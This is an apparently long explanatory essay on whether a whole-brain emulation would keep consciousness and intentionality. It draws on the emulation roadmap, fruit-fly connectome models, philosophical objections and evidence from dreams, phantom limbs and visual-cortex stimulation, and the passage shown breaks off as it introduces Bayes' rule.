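# Would a Whole-Brain Emulation Keep Consciousness and Intentionality?

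## What would a whole-brain emulation have to preserve?

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the causal workings of its parts at some chosen level of detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain that scientists hope to learn from such models how perception and memory arise from neural circuits, and that clinicians would like to test treatments on them. Other people hope to go on living as an emulation, which they usually call "mind uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts that goal a few decades away. For most scientific purposes, a model that works and behaves as the brain does would be enough. But for someone who hopes to live on as software, the emulation would also have to have experiences, and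 thoughts that are about something, as the original person did.

### From a scan to a running model

To emulate a whole brain, researchers would scan the structure of one brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that still provides the field's definitions, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expect the model to behave in essentially the same way as the original brain.

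Work on the fruit fly illustrates the steps on a small scale. Microscopists cut a fly's brain into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photographed each one. FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and volunteers, used the images to trace 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons affect one another. Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned this wiring map, or connectome, into a model in which every neuron adds up its incoming current, fires at a threshold and resets. They read the strength of each connection off the map and multiplied it by a single constant found by trial and error (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they ran the model and switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Experimenters later activated in living flies the neurons that the model had picked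 out, and some of its predictions held while others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

A wiring map is only the first of these steps. It records which neurons touch which and how often, but it leaves out how strong each signal is, how the contacts change with learning, and how a burst of a signalling chemical would affect the whole network. It also can't be run as a simulation by itself. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, notes that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, yet nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. How much more than wiring a model needs is a question about grain, the level of detail at which one describes or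 copies a brain.

A chatbot that imitates a person runs, but it is not an emulation because it does not contain a model of the person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, because those leave patterns in the text. But the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many brains could have written the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the chatbot will probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the stored trace of the event or report that it had none.

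Sandberg and Bostrom formally define the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose a system has input *I* and a state *x* that changes under a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system *simulates* the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if its own rule of change is also *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Two programs that sort lists by different steps can produce the same results, so each simulates the other without emulating it. Some of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 fall short even of simulation. The programmer of a fly that played a rhythm game said publicly that the fly had overlearned one track and could not play others, and Mineault adds that it made little use of its visual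 input.

Brains very probably contain chaotic processes, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common, so no model will follow its original moment by moment for long. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this problem with the strict definition and accept a weaker standard, under which the emulation may diverge as long as it stays within the range of what the original would have done under the same noise. An emulation therefore has to preserve the brain's causal organisation rather than a particular sequence of events. Causal organisation is the pattern of how the parts affect one another, including how they would respond to inputs and disturbances that never occur.

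### Emulating a brain and emulating a mind

Researchers who met this standard would have emulated a brain, but not necessarily a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom define a brain emulator as software that models the states and dynamics of a brain at a fairly fine grain. They count it as a mind emulation only if it is detailed and correct enough to "produce the phenomenological effects of a mind".

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange their success criteria in levels, starting with a parts list. A higher level is a model that shows typical brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking. Above that is an emulation of an individual, whose activity resembles that of one brain more than any other and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Observers could check all of this from outside. The mind emulation is higher still, and it must have subjective states of the same kind as the original brain would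 have produced. Sandberg and Bostrom decline to examine that criterion because of the conceptual difficulties of consciousness, and they note that it is not obvious how far success at lower levels would guarantee it. They have no separate criterion for intentionality. The closest is the requirement to keep memories, but whether a copied memory trace is a memory *of* anything is part of the question. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, concludes that what one should test for in an emulation depends heavily on what one already assumes in the philosophy of mind.

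Whether the emulation would be the same person as the original is a separate question. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has all of his conscious states but is a different person. Even a firm answer about the emulation's experience would therefore not settle whether the original person survives.

### Experience and aboutness

Philosophers in this debate use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in a certain state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the taste of chocolate. Even after a chemist had described the chocolate and a neuroscientist had described the taster's brain, there would still be the taste as the taster experiences it.

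Intentionality is the property a mental state has when it is about something. This technical term has no special connection with intending. If someone believes that her keys are in her coat, her belief is about the keys and the coat, even if she left the keys on the table. A state's content is what it represents, in this case that the keys are in the coat.

Consciousness and intentionality usually occur together. A person who sees a bus has an experience and is aware of a bus. But in dreamless sleep she still believes that her keys are in her coat, even though she is experiencing nothing. An argument that an emulation would keep one property may therefore not show that it would keep the other.

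### The argument for preservation

The case for thinking that an emulation would keep both rests on three premises.

1. What happens in a person's brain fixes what that person experiences and thinks about.
2. What does the fixing there is the brain's causal organisation at some grain, not its material.
3. A computer running a faithful emulation has that organisation.

So the emulation has the same experiences and thoughts.

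The conclusion follows only if the grain stays the same throughout. If experience depends on the organisation of molecules and the emulation copies only that of neurons, premises 2 and 3 may each be true at some grain without together proving the conclusion. "Faithful" therefore has to mean faithful at whatever grain matters. The conclusion is also conditional on a faithful emulation being built. Showing that the scan would be impossibly expensive, or that no computer could calculate what a neuron does, would give a reason to doubt that anybody will ever build one, but it would not refute the argument. Chalmers likewise treats the possibility of a perfect functional copy as a substantive assumption, and grants it to ask whether the copy would be conscious.

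Premise 1 implies that two people whose brains went through exactly the same processes must feel and think the same things, whatever their bodies, surroundings or pasts. Some philosophers deny this because they hold that the living body, or its dealings with the world, is part of what experience consists in. Others deny it because they hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, or on how her inner states acquired their functions. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is otherwise a sceptic about emulation, but thinks the embodied mind is a small obstacle, because engineers who could copy a whole brain could surely add sensory inputs, motor outputs and some objects to interact with. That may be right as engineering, but it gives up premise 1, since the brain alone would then not have been enough. It is also less clear how anyone would add a past.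 Sandberg and Bostrom make a weaker assumption than premise 1, that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough for accurate *behaviour*.

The best-known disagreement is over premise 2. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal organisation at some level of detail, not on the material that realises it, so silicon would do as well as cells if its parts affected one another in the right way. Defenders of the biological view hold that consciousness requires particular properties of living tissue or living organisms. Chalmers argues that if the biological view is right, uploads cannot be conscious and nobody survives consciously as one, whereas uploads almost certainly can be conscious if functionalism is right. He sides with the functionalists, writing that we have no idea how either a silicon or a neural system could be conscious, and that he knows of no principled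 difference that would favour neurons.

So far, this argument is about the burden of proof. A biological theorist can reply that the two cases are not equally well supported, even though both lack an explanation, because the one kind of conscious system we know of is biological. Chalmers's case therefore depends more on his further argument, which imagines replacing neurons one at a time. Campero and colleagues suggest that defenders of the biological view need not credit carbon with a special inner nature and may simply think it is the better building material. A critic who objects only that emulators copy too little of the chemistry may be a functionalist who thinks the functions that matter occur at a finer level of detail.

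Functionalism alone does not determine whether computers can be conscious, so the argument needs a third premise. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the broad thesis that the mind is a system of functions leaves open how those functions are realised. Even the narrower thesis that consciousness depends on *computational* organisation does not settle the matter. Campero and colleagues point out that someone could hold that the right computation has to be analogue, and so deny that any digital machine is conscious.

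Critics who call an emulation a mere simulation say that premise 3 confuses having an organisation with describing one. They argue that the computer manipulates symbols that stand for neurons, but nothing in it affects anything else in the way that neurons do. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if the machine really has the relevant internal organisation, it is a physical case of that organisation and not only a model of it, and the critic ought to identify what is missing. That seems a fair demand, though a critic could in turn ask the defender to show that the organisation is there.

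Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system, which is roughly how far the system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole. According to IIT, the relevant parts of a computer are its circuits, and these may have nothing like the structure of a brain, whatever program they run. If "organisation" in the argument means physical cause-effect structure, defenders of IIT can accept premise 2 and deny premise 3. If it means the pattern that the program reproduces, they dispute premise 2 instead. Either way, they reject the conclusion without claiming that only living things are conscious.

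### Four possible outcomes

Because experience and aboutness may depend on different things, an emulation could keep both, either or neither.

| Experience | Aboutness | Who would expect this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | A functionalist about both, who thinks that the brain's inner workings also settle what a thought is about |
| Kept | Lost | A functionalist about experience who accepts teleosemantics, on which content depends on functions that come from a history of selection or learning, and who thinks that a newly built emulation has no such history |
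| Lost | Kept | Someone who holds the biological view of experience but is a functionalist about belief |
| Lost | Lost | Someone who holds the biological view and also thinks that the basic kind of aboutness comes from experience itself, a position called phenomenal intentionality |

The idea that an emulation could have beliefs without experiences attracts people because functionalism is more plausible for beliefs than for sensations. Mandelbaum observes that a state would hardly count as a belief if perception never caused it, it supported no inferences, and it never combined with a desire to produce action. The greenness of an experience of green does not seem to consist in a causal role like this.

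He doubts that the combination is stable. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without experience might have no desires. On many theories, a state is a belief partly because it works together with desires to cause action, so an emulation without desires would have no beliefs either. More speculatively, he adds that people feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and some philosophers think that a state without that discomfort would not be a belief.

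All of this depends on whether wanting requires feeling. Mandelbaum says that it seems to, but does not claim to have proved it. A functionalist about desire can answer that a state that makes a system search for water until it has drunk is a desire for water, whether or not the system feels thirsty.

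## How much of the brain must a faithful emulation copy?

The plausibility of the argument for preservation depends on how much detail a faithful emulation must copy. Critics could hardly object that a copy of every particle in the brain leaves something out, but nobody knows how to build a computer that could run one. Engineers are much closer to copying only the wiring, though it is doubtful that wiring alone determines what a person feels. The argument needs an emulation that is simple enough to run but detailed enough to include whatever experience and thought depend on.

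In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to have all the relevant properties of the original system, so how much of the brain it must copy depends on which properties are relevant. Matching only the brain's inputs and outputs is closer to their standard for a simulation, although Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, takes it to be their standard for an emulation.

### From spiking neurons to molecules

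Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop that led to their roadmap. At the three coarsest levels, a model represents mental modules, whole brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons. The other eight range from individual neurons down to quantum physics.

| Level | Name | What a model at this level adds |
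|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and the state of chemical modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
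| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

At level 4, the modeller specifies the voltage at which a neuron fires. At level 5, the model has to produce the firing from the behaviour of ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. Finer levels take much more computing power, but a modeller working at a coarser level needs more understanding, because they have to know what the omitted chemistry would have done.

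In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer is probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical messengers contribute. These estimates cover the detail needed to reproduce a brain's activity and behaviour, not the level of detail at which experience depends on the brain.

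A coarse model can replace a finer one only where the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large-scale events are not sensitive to the details of small-scale ones. Computers have it, so one can predict what a program will do from its logic operations without following the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large swirls requires modelling the small ones. In the brain, scale separation might occur at the synapse, if a simple rule for its effect on signals could stand in for its chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no scale separation at any level, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

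Scanning alone won't show where the separation lies. In *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Koene complains that the roadmap deals almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure and does not address system identification, the task of working out from measurements what rule an unknown component follows. The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard that can be. It has only about 300 neurons, but according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half of them while the worm is held still and less than a third while it crawls. The failure to emulate the worm may therefore come from too few measurements, so it is only weak evidence that worms have some ingredient no model could include.

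### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that hopes for emulation rest on choosing the wrong level. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Most theorists who think that the brain's functional organisation fixes the mind find the connectome the most plausible level for that organisation.
2. If they are right, differences below the level of the neuron should make no difference to a person's psychology unless they change the wiring.
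3. But neuromodulators and hormones, which the wiring diagram omits, change what neurons do and how people feel.
4. So the wiring does not fix the mind.
5. One must therefore hold either that consciousness depends on the specific biological material, or that it depends on functional organisation at a level finer than the neuron.

The evidence for the third premise is good. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, are chemicals that alter how neurons respond to their other inputs. They can make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol affect aggression. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations within minutes, almost certainly without altering the connectome. Mandelbaum points out that being calm or excited is a psychological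 state, and that many people regard their calm or energy as central to who they are. An emulation that copied only a person's wiring might therefore have a different temperament from that person.

He thinks both ways of accepting the conclusion are bad for emulation. If consciousness depends on the biological material, a computer can't have it. If it depends on a finer functional organisation, researchers will have to scan and understand far more than the wiring, and emulation loses its main attraction, that one could copy a brain without understanding it in depth.

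The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that this is not new. He says that every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years has considered how much of the inside of a neuron to copy, and that almost everyone expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient. The 2008 roadmap supports his account. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation would probably have to model every interaction involving neuromodulators, because these affect mood, learning and consciousness. They also thought it somewhat likely that an emulation would need to include the body's chemistry. They expected this part of the model to be simple compared with the neurons, because they estimated that human metabolism involves only 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or more slowly.

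An emulation can include chemistry as well as wiring. For example, a modeller could add a variable for the local concentration of dopamine that raises or lowers the voltage at which nearby neurons fire. This means accepting a functionalism below the level of the neuron. Mandelbaum considers that a serious concession, and he warns that emulation would be out of reach if it required a molecule-for-molecule copy. But his evidence from drugs and hormones supports only a move from level 4 to level 5 or 6, because it shows that the concentrations of certain chemicals matter, not that the position of each molecule does.

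They also don't show that the material itself is essential. Serotonin may affect how a person feels only through its effects on neurons, in which case anything with the same effects would work as well. Mandelbaum's dilemma is a strong objection to the view that a wiring map is enough, but it mostly just makes emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom conceive it harder to build. Schons lists wiring, some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in wiring through activity as the minimum for an emulation, and notes that no existing model has all of them.

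### Seeing more letters than one can report

Mandelbaum has another argument for the biological view, taken from the philosopher Ned Block. A commenter on Hanson's post, who had attended a class Mandelbaum and Block taught together, complained that Hanson had skipped the paper's central argument, but added that the argument probably fails.

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people an array of letters, for example three rows of four. When he asked them to report as many letters as they could, they managed three or four of the twelve. In other trials, he cued one row after the letters had disappeared, and people could report three or four letters from that row, whichever row he cued. Since they didn't know in advance which row he would pick, they must still have had information about most of the letters when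 the cue came.

People in such experiments seem to see all the letters. Block concludes that they consciously experience all twelve but can get only three or four into the part of the mind that reasons and reports. He calls this phenomenal overflow, because experience contains more than the person can access. If he is right, it is a problem for global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, so every letter people consciously saw should have been available to report. Mandelbaum presents higher-order thought theory, on which a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, as facing the same difficulty. Overflow is not a problem for a biological theorist, who holds that the right tissue makes a state conscious whether or not the person can report it.

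Workspace theorists answer that each letter was available, in the sense that the person would probably have reported it if Sperling had cued its row, even though people couldn't report all the letters together. If being conscious means being available in this sense, the theory allows that people were conscious of the whole array. But the brain may instead have held the letters unconsciously for a moment, until the cue brought one row into consciousness, and people's impression of having seen every letter clearly may be mistaken. The experiment can't easily exclude this, because Sperling could count only the letters that people reported.

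If overflow is real, though, it would refute theories that tie consciousness to report, but functionalism is much broader than those theories. The visual system briefly kept information about the twelve letters and passed some of it on when the cue arrived. That process has a causal organisation, and a functionalist can hold that experience depends on the organisation at this stage, before reasoning and speech. A faithful emulation would copy this stage too, so in Sperling's experiment it should report three or four letters from any cued row, as the original person did. The argument from overflow to the biological view therefore also needs the premise that no functional organisation in the visual system could account for the extra experience.

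### Can a model leave out the chemistry?

A more general challenge comes from Euan, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan considers the claim that a computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface could simulate a brain at its normal speed and thereby have the same conscious experience. For this to be true, the brain must have an abstraction, a description that omits most of the physical detail, that meets three conditions. It must be simple enough for the computer to run. It must be causally closed, so that one can predict its later states from its earlier states alone. And it must be complete for experience, so that someone who fully understood how experience depends on the brain could tell from it what the person was experiencing. Euan thinks the brain probably has no such abstraction.

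Whether a model is simple enough to run depends on its level of detail. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The processors took two minutes to compute each second of brain time. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and used only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Simulating a whole brain with very simple neurons is nearly feasible, but simulating every atom is far beyond any computer on Earth. Euan's limits on size and speed are practical, however, so an emulation that ran 120 times slower than a brain could still be faithful.

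Most of Euan's case concerns causal closure. A model that includes only the firing of neurons isn't causally closed, because firing also depends on things the model omits. Euan's example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. ATP helps to spread waves of calcium through astrocytes, which are not neurons but influence them. It also breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less. Inside neurons, ATP is used to make a messenger molecule that changes how they respond to later signals. A modeller who adds ATP must then account for the temperature, electric fields and ion channels that affect its movements, and each addition makes the model harder to run.

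Euan adds that there was no selection pressure to keep the levels separate. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but a brain never has to run on another brain's hardware. The separation also wastes energy, and new mechanisms tend to evolve from existing processes.

Commenters on the post objected that nothing is perfectly closed. One had a laptop with a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, though no abstract description of a computer would mention it. Euan agreed that closure comes in degrees, but gave no figure for how much error to tolerate. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly suggest that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. People think coherently even though their synapses are unreliable. Noise also creates some evolutionary pressure to separate the levels after all, because an animal whose decisions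 depended on the position of single molecules would behave erratically. Average levels of ATP or adenosine may still matter, but a model can include them.

Another commenter said that one would have to show that a mechanism does something important, not just that it might, and that leaving ATP out might simply remove a source of error. Euan replied that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one of them probably matters. That is plausible, but if only a few matter, a modeller can add them. Euan's conclusion holds only if modellers must keep adding mechanisms forever, or until the model is too large to run. Neuroscientists have not established whether this is so.

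It is hardest to test whether a model is complete for experience. A causally closed model could predict every movement and still leave out something experience depends on. But speech is a kind of movement, so whatever the model left out couldn't affect anything people say about their experience. A model can also be complete without being closed. For example, experience might depend only on the pattern of firing, and ATP might matter only because it helps produce that pattern. The emulation would then have to get ATP's effects right, even though ATP would not be part of what experience consists in.

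Euan's conclusion is only about whether a model would have the *same* experiences as the original. A model that leaves out some chemistry might have somewhat different experiences, as a person does when short of sleep. Euan treats whether it could be conscious at all as a separate question.

### What the simulated flies can do

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much one can predict from wiring. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues gave all of the roughly 127,400 neurons in their model the same equation:

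d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

*v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *T* is 20 milliseconds. Without input, *v* drifts back to *V*, and the neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts. Each time a neuron fires, it raises the input *g* of every neuron it connects to if its predicted neurotransmitter is excitatory, and lowers it if the neurotransmitter is inhibitory. The change is 0.275 millivolts per synapse, the constant the team found by trial and error, and it fades within milliseconds. The equation does not represent a neuron's shape, the fly's hunger or the level of any neuromodulator.

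Press reports greatly simplified this model's results. Futurism reported in March 2026 that it predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. *The first multi behavior brain upload*, in which Human Progress reprints an announcement from the company Eon Systems, gives the same figure. Other reports gave 91%. In the paper, 91% is the share of 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments. Many of these predictions came from a single experiment, and without it the share falls to 84%.

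The 95% probably also comes from that experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its feeding tube. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. So 101 of the 106 predictions were right, or 95%. But only 14 types caused the movement, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. The model identified 10 of the 14. That is a good result for so simple a model, but it concerns one movement in response to artificial stimulation, which is much narrower than "motor behaviour" suggests.

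The model's behavior clearly depends partly on the wiring. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the feeding neuron fire in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with all of the runs with the real wiring. The model also predicted that a certain group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Biologists had previously thought that these neurons attract flies to food.

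The model's mistakes are just as informative. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulator. When they interfered with a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent, which supports this idea. Another cell type, Phantom, probably triggers feeding by inhibiting a neuron that is itself inhibitory. In the model, no neuron fires until something excites it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. We would expect failures like these if Mandelbaum's third premise is true, and here they occur in an animal with a far simpler brain than ours. A modeller could address them by adding neuropeptides and background firing.

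Eon Systems gave the model a body in March 2026. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the video showed a copy of a biological brain "making a body move", and not a learned policy imitating biology. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body (a real fly has over a thousand), and turns them into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, then move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the movement, and it calls the model's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because that activity has little influence on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger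 are largely missing. Eon Systems warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

The difficulty arose partly because the map the team used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, a consortium published a map of a male fly that includes both, with over 166,000 neurons, as Live Science reported in *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer because it lets modellers connect a simulated brain to a simulated body along the fly's own pathways.

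Most of the demonstrations that spread online afterwards didn't do this. In one, a developer fed the brightness and colour of the video game *Doom* into the model's visual neurons and assigned the resulting activity to moving, turning and shooting. IlSoftware.it's article *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out that the developer designed those assignments, which do not reproduce how a fly controls its body. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or used training to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault, who says nobody has uploaded a fly, comments that the connectome is then irrelevant, since training can produce the behaviour whatever the wiring.

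Even a much better fly model would be an uncertain guide to human brains. Fly brains are wired much the same from one fly to the next, and the wiring largely determines what they do. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex, according to Mineault. An emulation of a person would have to capture what that person's brain had learned.

The experiments also measured only behaviour, not experience. Shiu and colleagues discovered that their model of Usnea was missing something because real flies extended their feeding tubes when the model predicted that they would not. If flies have experiences, and the model also lacks something that those experiences depend on but that doesn't affect how a fly moves, comparing the model's predictions with the fly's movements would not reveal what is missing.

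## How much of perception is produced inside the brain?

Unlike flies, people can report what they experience. Their reports show that an experience can occur without the object that would normally cause it, and can change while everything outside the head stays the same. Dreamers see faces with their eyes shut, amputees feel hands they no longer have, and blind people see flashes when electrodes pass current through their visual cortex. In each case, brain activity seems to make the difference. A natural inference is that reproducing the activity would reproduce the experience, which would support the first premise of the argument for preservation, that what happens in a person's brain determines what that person experiences.

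The inference can end in any of three claims, which need different evidence.

1. The momentary claim: in a person with a body and a past, brain activity at a given moment is enough for the experience at that moment, whatever is going on outside.
2. The isolation claim: the same activity would be enough in a brain that had never had a body or a past.
3. The material claim: the organisation of that activity would be enough whatever the brain was made of.

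Anyone who expects an emulation to be conscious must accept the material claim, because a computer isn't made of cells. They must also accept the isolation claim, at least for a system whose own past began with a scan.

### Dreams

During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, people mostly ignore the sights and sounds around them. Yet when researchers wake them, they regularly describe dreams, some so like waking life that the dreamers had wondered whether they were awake.

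The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals. In *Of dreaming and wakefulness*, Llinás and Paré (1991) argued that the circuits connecting it with the cortex are in fundamentally equivalent states in REM sleep and in wakefulness, and that the difference is how much incoming signals affect them. On this view, waking perception is a kind of dream constrained by sensory input, and the brain can produce the experience of a scene when no such scene is present.

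The equivalence has limits. The sleep researcher Hobson points out that the brain in REM sleep is chemically different as well as cut off from its senses. It gets less of the neuromodulators serotonin and noradrenaline, and the brain stem uses a third, acetylcholine, to stimulate the visual system. He suggests that these changes help make dreams peculiar. If so, dreams are further evidence that a model of firing alone would leave out something that affects experience.

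Researchers also haven't established which brain activity goes with dreaming. In 2017, Francesca Siclari and colleagues woke sleepers repeatedly, asked whether they had been dreaming, and examined their brains' electrical activity just before each awakening. They reported that activity towards the back of the cortex distinguished dreaming from dreamless sleep. Wong and colleagues later used the same method with blinded analyses and found no significant difference, according to *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* (2020), a commentary that considers the method unreliable. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (2025) reviewed the field and still found no consensus. An engineer would have to consider this question only if the emulation could not copy everything in the brain.

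### Phantom limbs

Most people who lose a limb go on feeling it. *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment* cites a review of 15 studies in which 80% of amputees felt a phantom limb at some time. The experience therefore can't depend on signals from the limb. But it might depend on having once had the limb, so people born without one are a more interesting case.

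Some people born without a limb also feel a phantom one. Postal surveys put the share at 8 to 18%, according to *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators*, and other estimates are 20% or higher. In *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, Longo, Long and Haggard (2012) conclude that people don't need to remember a limb to feel it. They suggest that the cortex may have an inborn map of the whole body, or that a person may come to feel an arm by seeing other people's arms.

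Experiments have not decided between these explanations. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports on four people who were born without a limb and had no phantom. When the experimenters applied magnetic pulses through the skull to the motor cortex on the side opposite the missing limb, the stump muscles contracted, but nobody felt a phantom move. Peter Brugger and colleagues had earlier tested a person born without hands who had extremely vivid phantoms and did feel the phantom hand move. But the movement never felt like the twitch that ordinary amputees feel, and it often came long after the pulse, so it may have arisen differently from an amputee's phantom movements.

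*An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* describes another experiment, in which two people born without arms looked at pictures of arms that appeared to move. The one who had phantom arms perceived the movement as people with arms do, and the other did not. Phantoms of arms that never existed seem to have affected how someone saw other people's arms, but with only one person on each side of the comparison, it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the phantoms.

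Bodily history seems to affect how people's bodies appear in their dreams. In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* (2025), people born without a limb reported the fewest dreams in which their body was intact. Among people who lost a limb after birth, those who were older when they lost it dreamed of an intact body more often.

Some people born without a limb feel a phantom one. This supports slightly more than the momentary claim, because it shows that the brain can produce the experience of a body part it has never been connected to. But it is far from establishing the isolation claim, because these people have the rest of a body and have seen arms and hands all their lives, and most people born without a limb feel nothing where it would have been.

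### Electrodes in the visual cortex

With an electrode, researchers can start brain activity themselves and ask what the person sees, whereas with dreams and phantoms they have to work backwards from the experience to the activity behind it. Brindley and Lewin, and later Dobelle, found that applying current to the surface of the visual cortex makes people see phosphenes, which *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization* (2024) describes as small round flashes at particular places. Stimulation produces phosphenes in both sighted and blind people.

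Engineers are now trying to build useful vision out of these flashes. In the CORTIVIS project, surgeons implanted a grid of 96 needle-like electrodes in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that she saw phosphenes from 88 of the electrodes, and that electrodes as little as 0.4 millimetres apart produced separate ones. After training, she could recognise letters such as I, L, C, V and O, and she located objects without error in the tests. The surgeons removed the implant after six months without complications. Blind participants using Orion, another system with 60 electrodes, found fist-sized targets and detected a moving bar. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) cautions that producing phosphenes is still far from reproducing natural vision.

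This is the best evidence for the momentary claim. The woman's eyes sent her cortex nothing useful, and the experimenters chose which flash she saw by choosing an electrode. Still, a current that starts in one patch of cortex can spread to much of the brain, so the experience may depend on far more activity than the electrode caused directly. The experiment shows that stimulating the patch causes the flash, which philosophers call causal dependence, but not that the experience consists in what happens in the patch, which they call constitutive dependence.

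Stimulation can also change the visual system in unintended ways. *The unexpected sight* (2026) describes a trial participant who had been completely blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. After the stimulation experiments began, he started to see without stimulation and eventually could read large words. In such cases, experimenters have to distinguish what the electrodes make a person see from what the person sees through their eyes.

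The CORTIVIS study doesn't test the isolation claim either, because the woman in it had seen for about forty years before she went blind and presumably knew what a letter L looks like.

### Perception as inference

Predictive processing is a theory of why the brain so readily generates experience internally. Sensory signals are ambiguous. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the brain has to infer which is there. According to the theory, it does this by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting the prediction when the input differs.

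The underlying mathematics is Bayes' rule:

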